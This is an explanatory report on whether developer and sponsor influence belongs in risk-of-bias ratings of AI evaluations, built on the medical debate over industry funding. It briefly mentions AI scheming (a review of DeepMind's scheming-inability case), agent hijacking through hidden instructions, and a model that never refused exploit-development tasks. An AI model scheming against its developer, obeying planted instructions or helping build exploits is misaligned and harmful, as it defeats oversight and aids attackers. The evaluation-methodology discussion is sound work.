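# Developer and sponsor influence as a risk-of-bias domain for AI evaluations

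## How risk-of-bias rating works and who tests AI models

A risk-of-bias tool is a fixed procedure for judging how far a study's design and conduct could have distorted its result. Medical researchers use these tools in systematic reviews, in which a team collects the studies on a question and works out what they show together. The most common tools come from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of health research. A rater works through a fixed list of domains, each covering related sources of bias, and answers set questions about what the researchers did.

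Tests of AI models are also suited to risk-of-bias rating, because the company that built a model often runs the test itself. When someone else runs it, the company may still pay the tester, provide access to the model or have a say in what the tester publishes. A reader who knows this can only use their own judgment to decide how much to discount the result. A sponsor is anyone who pays for an evaluation or supplies what it needs. It is an open question whether developer and sponsor influence could become a separate risk-of-bias domain, with questions that two independent raters might answer the same way.

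### Bias and its lookalikes

Bias is systematic error. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) distinguishes it from random error by considering what would happen if researchers repeated the same study many times. If the study is merely imprecise, the results scatter around the right answer. If it is biased, they center on a wrong one, and a bigger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. For example, if a tester measures a model's hacking ability on 50 tasks, the score will be noisy, and using 5,000 tasks would reduce the noise. But if the tester never gave the model a way to run code, the score will be too low however many tasks are used.

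The same flaw can push results up in one study and down in another. Raters judge the *risk* of bias because nobody can usually tell from a single study how much bias it contains, and a flawed study may still reach the right answer. This distinction matters for a tool that would rate companies, because a "high risk" rating would not mean that anyone cheated or was careless. Surgeons know which operation they are performing, so even the best possible surgical trial carries some risk of bias from that knowledge. Similarly, an outside evaluator can work flawlessly and the evaluation can still carry some risk because the developer allowed only one week for it.

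Poor reporting is different from poor conduct, though many older quality scales confused the two. A paper can leave out a step that its authors did well, or describe in detail a step they did badly. Asking the authors what they did doesn't reliably help. Higgins, Altman and Sterne cite a survey in which 43% of 104 trialists said their data analysts had not known which patients got which treatment, while only 3% of the published articles reported this. They think the 43% figure is unlikely to be true. AI has its own reporting standards, such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers evaluations in developers' model reports, but a developer could fully and clearly describe a test that understated the model's capabilities.

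A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or other, that could influence a study, whether or not it does. In *IBIB* (2026), for example, all the authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells enterprise AI systems, and they ranked eleven systems from other companies, several of them competitors. This is a clear conflict, which they disclose. They tested no Iterate product, paid the full $245.99 cost of running the systems, and took no credits, discounts or early access from any vendor. The conflict is a reason for a rater to look harder. Whether it changed a score depends on how the authors chose the tasks and marked the answers, so a risk-of-bias question has to cover both steps.

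### How RoB 2 reaches a rating

RoB 2 is the 2019 successor to a Cochrane tool from 2008. It applies to randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get which treatment. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, give its five domains:

1. the randomisation process
2. deviations from the intended treatment
3. missing outcome data
4. measurement of the outcome
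5. selection of the reported result

Raters must use all five domains and cannot add others. Funding is not one of them. Jørgensen, Paludan-Müller and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* (2016) that critics of the 2008 tool had already complained about this omission.

Within each domain, the rater answers signalling questions, which are meant to be reasonably factual, with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same consequences, but "yes" requires firm evidence, while "probably yes" is a judgement. "No information" is for cases where the report doesn't give the relevant details and the circumstances don't justify a guess. For example, a rater can answer "probably yes" about the randomisation of a large trial that an experienced clinical trials unit ran for a regulator, even if the paper omits the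 details. This allowance would be awkward to apply to AI because it depends on trust in whoever ran the study, and that trust is in dispute when developers test their own models.

Question 1.2 in the official guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), illustrates how answers lead to a rating. The question is whether the trial kept the order of treatments hidden until each patient had joined and received an assignment. If a doctor can see that the next patient will get the placebo, she may hold back a very sick patient and enrol a healthier one, so the two groups differ before treatment starts. Question 1.3 is whether differences between the groups at the outset suggest that something went wrong. In a painkiller trial where a computer produced a random list, the answer to question 1.1 (was the order random?) is yes,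 and the default ratings for the domain are as follows.

| 1.2: order hidden? | 1.3: differences suggest a problem? | Default rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or probably yes | No, probably no or no information | Low risk |
| Yes or probably yes | Yes or probably yes | Some concerns |
| No information | No, probably no or no information | Some concerns |
| No information | Yes or probably yes | High risk |
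| No or probably no | Any answer | High risk |

If an independent pharmacy held the allocation list and the groups look alike, the trial is rated low risk in this domain. If the paper doesn't mention who held the list, the rating is "some concerns". If the clinic pinned the list to a noticeboard, the rating is high risk, even if the groups were well matched. The rater can override these default ratings but has to write down why, and should express concern only about problems big enough to affect the conclusion.

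The overall rating can be no better than the worst domain rating, and ratings of "some concerns" in several domains can make the overall rating "high risk". Cochrane discourages adding up points into a summary score because a score needs weights, and any particular set of weights is hard to justify. Raters may also record the likely direction of the bias, though Higgins and colleagues tell them not to guess without a clear rationale.

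A rating applies to a single result, not the whole paper. If the painkiller trial measured pain at three, six and eight weeks but published only the three-week figure because it looked best, that result would be at high risk in the fifth domain. The count of deaths in the same paper could still be at low risk, because there were no alternative figures to choose from. A system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, may contain dozens of results, and each would need its own rating.

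### What an AI evaluation consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. An evaluation is easier to rate when split into five parts. The first is the model version, often a checkpoint, which is a copy saved at a particular point in training. The second is the test, such as forty practice networks to break into. The third is elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out what the model can do through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. The fourth is the score, perhaps six networks out of forty, and the fifth is the claim based on that score, perhaps that the model gives attackers little help.

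What counts as an error depends on the claim, and so does the direction of error that favors the developer. If the claim is about what a determined attacker could do with the model, weak elicitation produces a score that is too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. On a coding benchmark that the developer will quote in its launch post, a score that is too high favors the developer. One system card can contain both kinds of result, so a rater would have to decide for each result which direction the developer would prefer.

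Testers differ mainly in how much they depend on the developer. Developers run many tests themselves, usually before release, and publish the results they choose in the system card. They also commission outside evaluators, or give them access that the public lacks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outsiders get the closest access in an embedded assessment, where they work inside the company with its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for clear contract terms on evaluator independence, but against barring everyone with past ties to a developer, since so few people have the expertise.

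Outsiders sometimes review a developer's reasoning instead of running tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's written argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme (to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes). The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. They expect outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives in developers' arguments about their own models.

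Government institutes also test AI models, but an institute's name on a report doesn't show whether it controlled the test. Adan and colleagues coded what each of the ten members of the international network of AI Safety Institutes did in the network's three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

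Finally, anyone can test a released model through public access without the developer's help, as *IBIB* did. Most third-party assessments today rely on public products and information, according to Brundage and colleagues. These testers need nobody's permission to publish, but they can't see the model's internals or any version that the developer hasn't released. Because the most independent evaluators often have the least access, ranking testers by independence doesn't rank them by overall quality.

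### Five conditions that could move a result

Developer or sponsor influence could enter an evaluation through five conditions:

1. Self-testing before release: a developer with a launch date and a free hand over the tasks and the elicitation can stop looking for a dangerous ability once the score is comfortably low.
2. Payment and selection of outside evaluators: an evaluator who hopes for the next contract may settle doubtful scoring decisions in the developer's favour.
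3. Control over publication: a developer with editorial control, meaning the power to change, approve or block a report (as distinct from a limited right to redact confidential facts), can keep unwelcome results out, so that the published ones look better than the full set.
4. Limits on access and time: an evaluator with a few days and nothing but a chat window will probably find fewer dangerous abilities and fewer failures than the model has.
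5. Disclosure of the model version and safeguards: if a report omits which checkpoint the evaluators tested, or which safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) were active, readers may apply the score to a product that behaves differently.

The fifth is a slightly odd fit because it isn't always a matter of bias. Higgins, Altman and Sterne distinguish whether a study answers its own question correctly from whether that question suits the reader's purpose, and only the first concerns bias. If a report names the checkpoint tested and limits its claim to that checkpoint, applying the score to the finished product is the reader's mistake. But if the report claims that the released product is safe based on tests of an earlier version, a rater should count the mismatch as bias.

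### Whether such a domain already exists

As of December 2026, no published risk-of-bias tool for AI safety studies appears to have a domain for developer or sponsor influence. The nearest equivalent comes from general machine learning. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews whether language models can replace specialised models on structured data such as tables and graphs. Rezaee built a six-domain instrument, SRB-6, for the review, arguing that clinical tools assume a treatment effect and don't transfer. Under one of its domains, "evaluative independence", a study is at high risk if only a system's own authors have evaluated it.

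Rezaee rated 17 of the 43 studies high risk on this domain, 26 low risk and none unclear. On contamination, meaning overlap between the test and the model's training data, 38 were unclear. The difference makes sense because a rater can mostly tell from the author lists who tested what. Those lists don't show payment terms or publication rights, so a domain that included them would probably have many more unclear ratings. SRB-6 covers only the self-testing condition, and Rezaee was the only rater.

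In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on keeping AI agents' plans safe. They also decided that RoB 2 did not directly apply, and rated the studies on construct validity, internal validity, generalizability and completeness of reporting. They did not extract funding sources, because their synthesis concerned technical content, not provenance. A study in which a company tested its own safety method could score well on all four criteria.

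Other documents address the subject without rating bias. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a checklist on which auditors state their relationships with the organisation they evaluate and how they handled any conflict of interest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) has checklist items for recording model access and versions. Adan and colleagues grade how much control an evaluator has over its tools and findings, but this grade describes the arrangement and does not show whether a particular score is inaccurate. How often such arrangements sway evaluators is also unsettled, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists when, why and how this happens among the topics that still need research.

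## Whether sponsorship belongs in a risk-of-bias tool: the dispute in medicine

Medical researchers have studied sponsors' influence for much longer than AI researchers have. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, they have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, many comparing company-funded trials with other trials. They still disagree about whether a risk-of-bias tool should have an item for funding.

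The 2008 Cochrane tool had no named domain for funding, so whether a company's money lowered a trial's rating depended partly on who reviewed it. Some reviewers marked down company-funded trials under "other bias", a catch-all alongside the tool's six named domains. *Prophylactic Activated Recombinant Factor VII in Liver Resection and Liver Transplantation*, a review of a blood-clotting drug, rated all four of its trials high risk under this heading because industry had paid for them, but low risk for missing data and selective reporting. *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) in Cochrane Reviews* (Lundh, 2018) reported that 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews had counted funding or conflicts of interest towards risk of bias.

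In 2013 Lisa Bero and Jonathan Sterne, both specialists in research methods, disagreed about whether Cochrane should make funding source a standard item in its risk-of-bias tool.

### Bero's case for a funding item

Bero gave five reasons, which Jørgensen and colleagues quote:

1. Funding source fits the definition of bias.
2. There is empirical evidence of bias related to funding.
3. The tool's existing criteria can't capture that bias.
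4. Risks of bias are not mutually exclusive.
5. Funding may bias results even when industry paid for every study in a review.

Most of the argument is about the third reason. If company-funded trials favour the company's drug because their blinding is worse, a rater who has already assessed blinding learns nothing more from the funding statement. Bero thought that funding could also bias trials in ways that raters miss when they assess the usual faults. She accused her opponents of assuming that reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), she and Quinn Grundy suggested that this further bias might come from how researchers frame the question, how they actually conduct the study, and whether they report it fully and accurately. For example, a trial can follow its procedures perfectly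 even though someone chose its question because the answer would help to sell the drug.

Her fourth reason answers the worry that a rater could count the same fault twice. If a sponsor leaves out an unwelcome outcome, a rater might mark the trial down for selective reporting and again for funding. In RoB 2 the worst domain sets the overall rating, so the second mark would often not change it, though an extra "some concerns" could help move a trial to "high risk".

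The fifth reason applies to reviews in which funding doesn't vary between studies. If the manufacturer paid for all ten trials of a drug, a funding item gives all ten the same rating and can't explain why their results differ. Bero argued that all ten may still be biased in the same direction. Pre-release tests of AI models often raise this problem, because outsiders need the company's permission to run the model.

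### Sterne's case for rating the mechanisms

In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) agreed that conflicts of interest were a huge problem and that reviewers dealt with them badly. But he saw little evidence that company-funded trials were more likely to have flawed methods or to be fraudulent. Drug companies employ skilled, experienced people who follow detailed written procedures. He thought the damage came mainly from reporting only some of a trial's outcomes, not reporting some trials at all, and choosing a convenient comparator (the drug or placebo a trial tests the new treatment against).

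A reviewer can look for each of these directly. Sterne wanted a new tool for the two reporting problems, with expert guidance on obtaining trial protocols, registry entries and the information that companies give to regulators. For comparators he recommended network meta-analysis, a statistical method that combines trials of many treatments to find the best one and can compare treatments that no trial tested head to head. He also wanted every Cochrane review to display the conflicts of interest behind its evidence and comment on them. He saw company funding as a reason to search harder for missing results and look closely at the comparator, but not in itself a reason to dismiss the evidence.

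Both wanted reviewers to record who paid for a trial, but they disagreed about whether the funding source should lower the trial's rating when the reviewer could find nothing else wrong. Sterne illustrated his position with two drugs.

### Vioxx: a visible result and a doubtful explanation

The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, with an older painkiller, naproxen. Rofecoxib belonged to a new class of drugs, the COX-2 inhibitors, that companies promoted as easier on the stomach. Merck funded the trial. Two of its 13 principal authors were Merck employees, and the other 11 had financial ties to the company.

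Patients on rofecoxib had fewer ulcer complications than patients on naproxen, but about five times the risk of a heart attack. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.7 to 14.5. The paper described this as consistent with a theory that naproxen protects the heart, in which case rofecoxib merely lacked that protection. In May 2001 a Merck press release reaffirmed the drug's "favourable cardiovascular safety". Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 because of the increased cardiovascular risk, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

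Sterne said the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face". The article gave the heart attack figures and named Merck as the funder, so a high-risk rating for funding would have added little for a careful reader. The reader needed to know how naproxen itself affects the heart, which a single trial of two drugs couldn't settle. A 2006 meta-analysis of many trials, cited by Sterne, found a moderate increase in vascular events with COX-2 inhibitors. It found a similar increase with high doses of ibuprofen and diclofenac, two other common painkillers, but not with high-dose naproxen. Rofecoxib's heart risk would probably have stood out much less in a comparison with ibuprofen or diclofenac. Sterne thought that Merck's interests had probably influenced the choice of comparator. If so, that influence made rofecoxib look better for the stomach but also made its heart risk more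 visible.

This example doesn't entirely favour Sterne. The most misleading part of VIGOR was its explanation of the heart attack figures, and a tool that rates numerical results one by one has no obvious place to assess an explanation. A funding item might at least have made readers suspicious of one that suited Merck so well. An AI evaluation could have the same problem if the score is correct but the developer's claim about it is too reassuring.

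### Tamiflu: sound trials and a biased collection

Reviewers of Tamiflu, an influenza drug, could not see all the trials. The published ones were favourable overall, and Sterne thought that a meta-analysis of them almost certainly left out negative studies. He saw little sense in rating the published trials at high risk of bias for this reason, because the omission biased the meta-analysis even if each trial in it was sound.

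Suppose a drug does nothing and its manufacturer runs ten excellent trials. By chance, five come out slightly in the drug's favour and five slightly against it. The manufacturer publishes only the five favourable ones. A rater who examines any one of these will find good randomisation, good blinding and a complete report, and can fairly rate it "low risk". But anyone who averages the five published results will see a benefit that doesn't exist.

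Sterne applied the same reasoning to outcomes within a trial. If a trial reports pain relief properly but leaves out a side effect, the pain result is no less accurate. The omission causes bias when someone pools the available evidence on the side effect. He therefore wanted reviewers to assess missing evidence once for each meta-analysis, not for each study. He made an exception for a result that researchers had picked from several versions, such as different measurements, analyses or subgroups, because that selection distorts the published result itself.

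His proposal depends on access to documents. Jefferson and colleagues, whose comments Jørgensen and colleagues collected, worked from clinical study reports, which describe trials much more fully than journal articles do. They wrote that a reviewer who has the original protocol can check whether reporting bias occurred instead of estimating the risk of it. They also found that the 2008 tool had no place for some of the facts they relied on, such as the dates of the protocol and of unblinding (when researchers learn which patients got which treatment).

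### What the largest review of sponsorship found

Bero's second and third reasons are claims about evidence, and the main source for them is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues updated in 2017. Bero therefore helped to produce the evidence that her argument relies on. The reviewers collected papers that had already compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. They found 75 such papers, 27 of them new since the previous edition, covering more than 8,000 trials.

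They summarised the comparisons as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a feature was equally common in industry-sponsored and other studies, and a ratio above 1 means that it was more common in the industry-sponsored ones.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
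| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusion agrees with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, about 64 in every 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The review graded this evidence as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. The interval for harms is so wide that it is consistent with almost any result. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* recounts that an earlier edition of the review, based on 48 papers, found industry-sponsored studies less likely to report harms, but the update does not confirm this.

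Industry-sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the standard risk-of-bias domains. They did better on blinding, and the paper found no difference in how researchers generated the random sequence, concealed it, followed up patients or selected outcomes to report. It concluded that there is an industry bias which standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain.

This is Bero's third reason almost word for word, but the finding also fits Sterne's view. He had complained that the tool's item on selective reporting worked poorly, with many "unclear" ratings and low agreement between raters. An insensitive item can miss a real difference between two groups of trials. Even a careful assessment of a published trial can't detect another trial that nobody published. The bias that Lundh and colleagues couldn't explain may therefore come from causes Sterne had already named, which the tool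 measured badly or not at all.

### Whether sponsorship causes the difference

The Cochrane review says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but its design can't establish that. The papers it collected often compared trials of different drugs for different diseases, and companies don't choose at random which drugs to test. A company that is good at picking effective drugs would have a high rate of favourable results even if all its trials were perfect. It may also pay for larger trials, which are more likely to reach statistical significance for the same true effect. The review couldn't pool effect sizes because the 19 papers on this reported their data too differently, so its main finding is about how often results were favourable, not how much sponsorship might inflate them.

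A better comparison is between trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, made this comparison for antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved in the trial (0.17 standard deviations on top of 0.35). Oostrom also confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker comparators, so the older comparisons mixed several effects together.

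She then looked for the cause. Sponsored trials were similar to the others in length, dose, enrolment and patients, and adjusting for these features barely changed the result. Adding unpublished trials shrank the gap, and she attributes most of the gap to publication bias. Trials that favoured the manufacturer's drug were more likely to be published. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. This mostly supports Sterne, but part of the effect remains unexplained. Oostrom's possible explanations include design choices she couldn't observe, manipulated data, publication bias she underestimated, and noise.

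*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) also tries to separate a company's money from its influence. It combines eight studies, covering 2,725 trials, that compared commercially funded trials with similar trials in the same meta-analyses. It reports a ratio of odds ratios, in which a value below 1 means that the commercially funded trials showed larger treatment effects. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which shows no clear effect. The researchers had planned in advance to split the eight studies into two groups. In the studies that looked only at whether a company paid, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). In those that looked at the risk that the funder influenced the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an average exaggeration of 12%.

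The second result is probably the most useful in this literature for anyone designing a tool for AI, because it suggests asking what the sponsor could do, not just who paid. It comes from a subgroup of a small set of studies, and the paper reporting it calls for confirmation, which a larger project may provide. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a database of 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. The preliminary ratio for commercial funding alone, from about a fifth of the data, is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which doesn't fully agree with the earlier finding that payment alone made no difference. The researchers had no report of who funded 35% of the trials.

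Sponsorship doesn't always shift results in the product's favour, either. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-sponsored animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs reported smaller effects than other studies did. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials wants to know if the drug works. An AI developer could have a similar incentive to get accurate results when it tests a model for its own engineers, but its incentives are very different when it writes the launch announcement.

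### Where Cochrane put conflicts of interest

Cochrane's methods group took up the question in autumn 2015, while it was developing RoB 2. According to Lundh, it decided to build a separate tool for conflicts of interest. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) published the new version in *RoB 2*. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* compares the two versions and shows that the "other bias" domain was removed. Without that domain, reviewers no longer had an official place to mark a trial down for its funding.

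Some reviewers included funding in their risk-of-bias assessments anyway. *Endoscopic versus surgical treatment for infected necrotizing pancreatitis* used RoB 2 and added funding as a further potential risk. *Gut Microbiome-Targeted Nutrition Interventions and Growth among Children* rated the risk higher where funders owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, which is closer to measuring influence than recording funding alone. But it also took study authors' declarations of conflicts as a sign that funders had not influenced the outcome. That doesn't follow, because a declaration shows that a conflict exists but not what the funder did.

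The separate tool is TACIT, the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials. Lundh and others searched for existing appraisal tools that mentioned conflicts of interest and found 27. None was designed to assess them, and each had only one or two short items on the subject. In *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe how a working group of 20 experts developed the new tool. They interviewed experienced trial researchers, who said that funders can sway a trial in various ways but that good management can limit this. They also tested a draft on likely users, who wanted more guidance on what to do when information is missing.

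With TACIT, a reviewer answers guidance questions about a trial's funders and main academic researchers, then judges whether there is "notable concern" about the trial as a whole. The reviewer separately records whether there was enough information to support that judgement. A similar record would be useful when assessing AI evaluations, where the terms between developer and evaluator are often secret. A rater could then distinguish an arrangement that appears to raise no concern from one whose terms haven't been disclosed.

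Lundh and Hróbjartsson (2019), in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, deliberately keep a rating of "notable concern" separate from a risk-of-bias rating. In Cochrane's training material, TACIT covers conflicts of interest, RoB 2 covers bias within a randomised trial, and RoB-ME covers bias from evidence missing across trials. The official scheme thus includes Sterne's distinction between VIGOR and Tamiflu. A reviewer who has notable concerns about some trials can leave those trials out and see whether the answer changes.

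TACIT has taken a long time to develop. The developers held their final consensus meeting in May 2025. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* offers reviewers an unpublished version and lists early 2026 as the manuscript submission date. Cochrane held a training webinar on the tool in February 2026. As of December 2026, no journal article appears to have presented the finished tool, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

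### The opposite choice in environmental health

The Navigation Guide, a method environmental health researchers use to review the effects of chemicals and pollutants, includes financial conflict of interest as a risk-of-bias domain, as Bero wanted. The rater asks whether the study was free of support from a company or other party with a financial interest in the exposure under study, such as a manufacturer of the chemical. This domain receives its own rating, as do confounding, exposure measurement and selective reporting. The possible ratings are low, probably low, probably high and high. *Relationship between destructive leadership styles and health workers' mental health* uses an adapted version of the method with the same scale.

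The choice makes more sense in that field than it might in drug research. Nobody can ethically randomise people to breathe a pollutant, so most human evidence comes from observational studies, which often have no public protocol or registration. If reviewers can't see whether a study's authors dropped an inconvenient analysis, the authors' funding may be their best clue. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, guidance for reviews of research on harmful industries such as tobacco, cites sponsorship bias as an example of where blanket use of standard review guidance can lead reviewers to misleading conclusions.

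The Navigation Guide's domain gives the same rating to a company-funded study whose authors had full control of their data and to one whose sponsor rewrote the paper, a weakness Sterne would expect. The domain also depends on disclosure, and in the review of leadership styles, only five of the included articles named a funding source.

### Whether AI evaluations leave the records that Sterne's answer needs

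Sterne's advice to rate the mechanisms directly seems sound when reviewers can see them. In drug research they often can, through protocols, registries and regulators' files. AI evaluations have only partial substitutes for these sources, and for some purposes they have none.

A protocol is a plan, written before researchers see the data, that specifies the main outcome and the analysis, so a reviewer can tell whether the published result is the planned one. Some AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for, but these frameworks usually don't specify the tasks, the model's tools or the number of attempts. If a developer reports that its model solved six of forty hacking tasks, a rater generally can't tell whether this was the planned test or the mildest of several.

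Registries reveal studies that nobody published. There appears to be no public registry in which AI developers must enter an evaluation before they run it, and this gap may matter more than it did in medicine. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage clinical trial at $35 million, and a trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so even an unpublished one leaves traces. A developer can rerun an AI test overnight with a different prompt and delete the output without anyone outside the company knowing. It is also unclear where one AI study ends and the next begins. Choosing the best of ten runs biases a single result if the runs count as versions of that result, but it biases the collection of studies if each run counts as a study. Under Sterne's approach, these two kinds of bias need different tools.

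Using regulators' files, Jefferson and colleagues could check trials against detailed reports that companies had written for a purpose other than publication. Governments have begun to ask AI developers for some information about their tests, but outside reviewers have no similar way to get the full records. They mostly have the system card, and sometimes an outside evaluator's report.

The comparator problem is easier to deal with. A developer may claim that its new model gives attackers no more help than an older one, which serves as the comparator. Once both models are on sale, anyone can run them on the same tasks with the same tools, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a trial. Such a check would have helped with VIGOR, but it can't be done on an unreleased model, or on a version the developer tested without safeguards and never released.

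For now, AI is closer to environmental health than to drug research, and there is a reasonable case for rating developer influence as a stand-in for mechanisms that raters can't see. The case gets weaker whenever a developer opens its records. If two companies test their own models, one might publish a dated plan and the logs of every run, while the other publishes a single score. Raters who considered only who paid would rate them the same, but raters who considered what each developer could have changed or left out would rate them differently. They could also use the first company's logs to check directly for selective reporting.

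## Developers testing their own models before release

A developer that tests its own model can influence the result at every stage, from the choice of risks to the wording of the conclusion. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the companies that build the most advanced models largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, which results become public and how people interpret them.

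Suppose a developer plans to launch a coding model in three weeks and wants a high score on a coding benchmark for its announcement. It also has to run the model on forty hacking tasks, and its safety policy requires stronger safeguards if the model solves seven or more. The same team may run both tests while hoping for a high score on the coding benchmark and a low score on the hacking tasks.

| Choice | How it could flatter the model's coding | How it could play down the model's hacking |
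|---|---|---|
| What to test | Report coding because the model is good at it | Leave out the kinds of attack the model is good at |
| Benchmark | Pick one that resembles the training data | Pick tasks too hard for any current model |
| Elicitation | Tune the prompt and allow many attempts | Allow one attempt with few tools |
| Comparison | Run rival models at weaker settings | Compare with an older model that already helps attackers |
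| Threshold | Count a tiny lead as a win | Set the limit after seeing the score |
| Runs to report | Publish the highest | Publish the lowest |
| Wording | Turn a coding score into a claim about general ability | Turn six solved tasks into "little help to attackers" |

These choices need not be dishonest. A team under time pressure may look for mistakes only when a result is disappointing.

### Which results favour the developer

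Developers usually want their models to score high on useful abilities, such as coding, and low on dangerous ones, such as hacking. They also want safeguard tests to show a high refusal rate on harmful requests, because this reassures customers and regulators. Self-testing is therefore more likely to raise coding and refusal scores and lower hacking scores than the reverse.

Alarming results can also be good for business. A developer that says its model can break into corporate networks is telling buyers how powerful the model is. The announcement may also help the developer win government contracts, or strengthen the case for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. These incentives could push a hacking score up.

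A rater could deal with this by asking what depends on the result. A low score benefits the developer if seven solved tasks would force it to delay its launch, while a high score benefits it if the launch announcement promotes the hacking score. Sometimes both are true, and then it is probably best to leave the direction of bias unrecorded, in line with the RoB 2 guidance for cases with no clear rationale.

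### Choosing what to test

A developer that doesn't test its model for a risk has no bad results to report. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no benchmark results for hacking, safeguards or agent security, which includes a model's resistance to attackers who try to hijack it with hidden instructions. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covered all three in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that the model never refused to help in ten tasks on developing software exploits. But a missing result isn't always a bad one, since CAISI also found that no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against the model, a result Z.ai could have advertised.

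In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues compared what developers and outsiders publish about seven social impacts, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. They collected 186 reports developers issued with their models and 248 post-release sources, mostly by third parties. Annotators scored the level of detail on each impact from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations 2.64.

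Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each impact. Those sources were therefore likely to contain one, while a developer's report scored zero for every impact it left out. The scores also measure detail rather than accuracy.

Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with people at model developers are better evidence about motives. One interviewee called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Developers' reporting of their environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Since they had reported it before, the decline probably reflects weaker incentives more than technical difficulty.

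Once a developer has chosen a subject, it has to choose a benchmark. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3% of the possible combinations. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, covers 64.2%, but it uses only 14 benchmarks, which makes full coverage much easier to achieve.

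A score missing from a developer's published results could mean that the benchmark was out of date, that the test cost too much or that the model did badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes this ambiguity for two models, Param2 and Krutrim-2. Their developers reported no score on GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, and the public record doesn't show whether they skipped the test or withheld the result.

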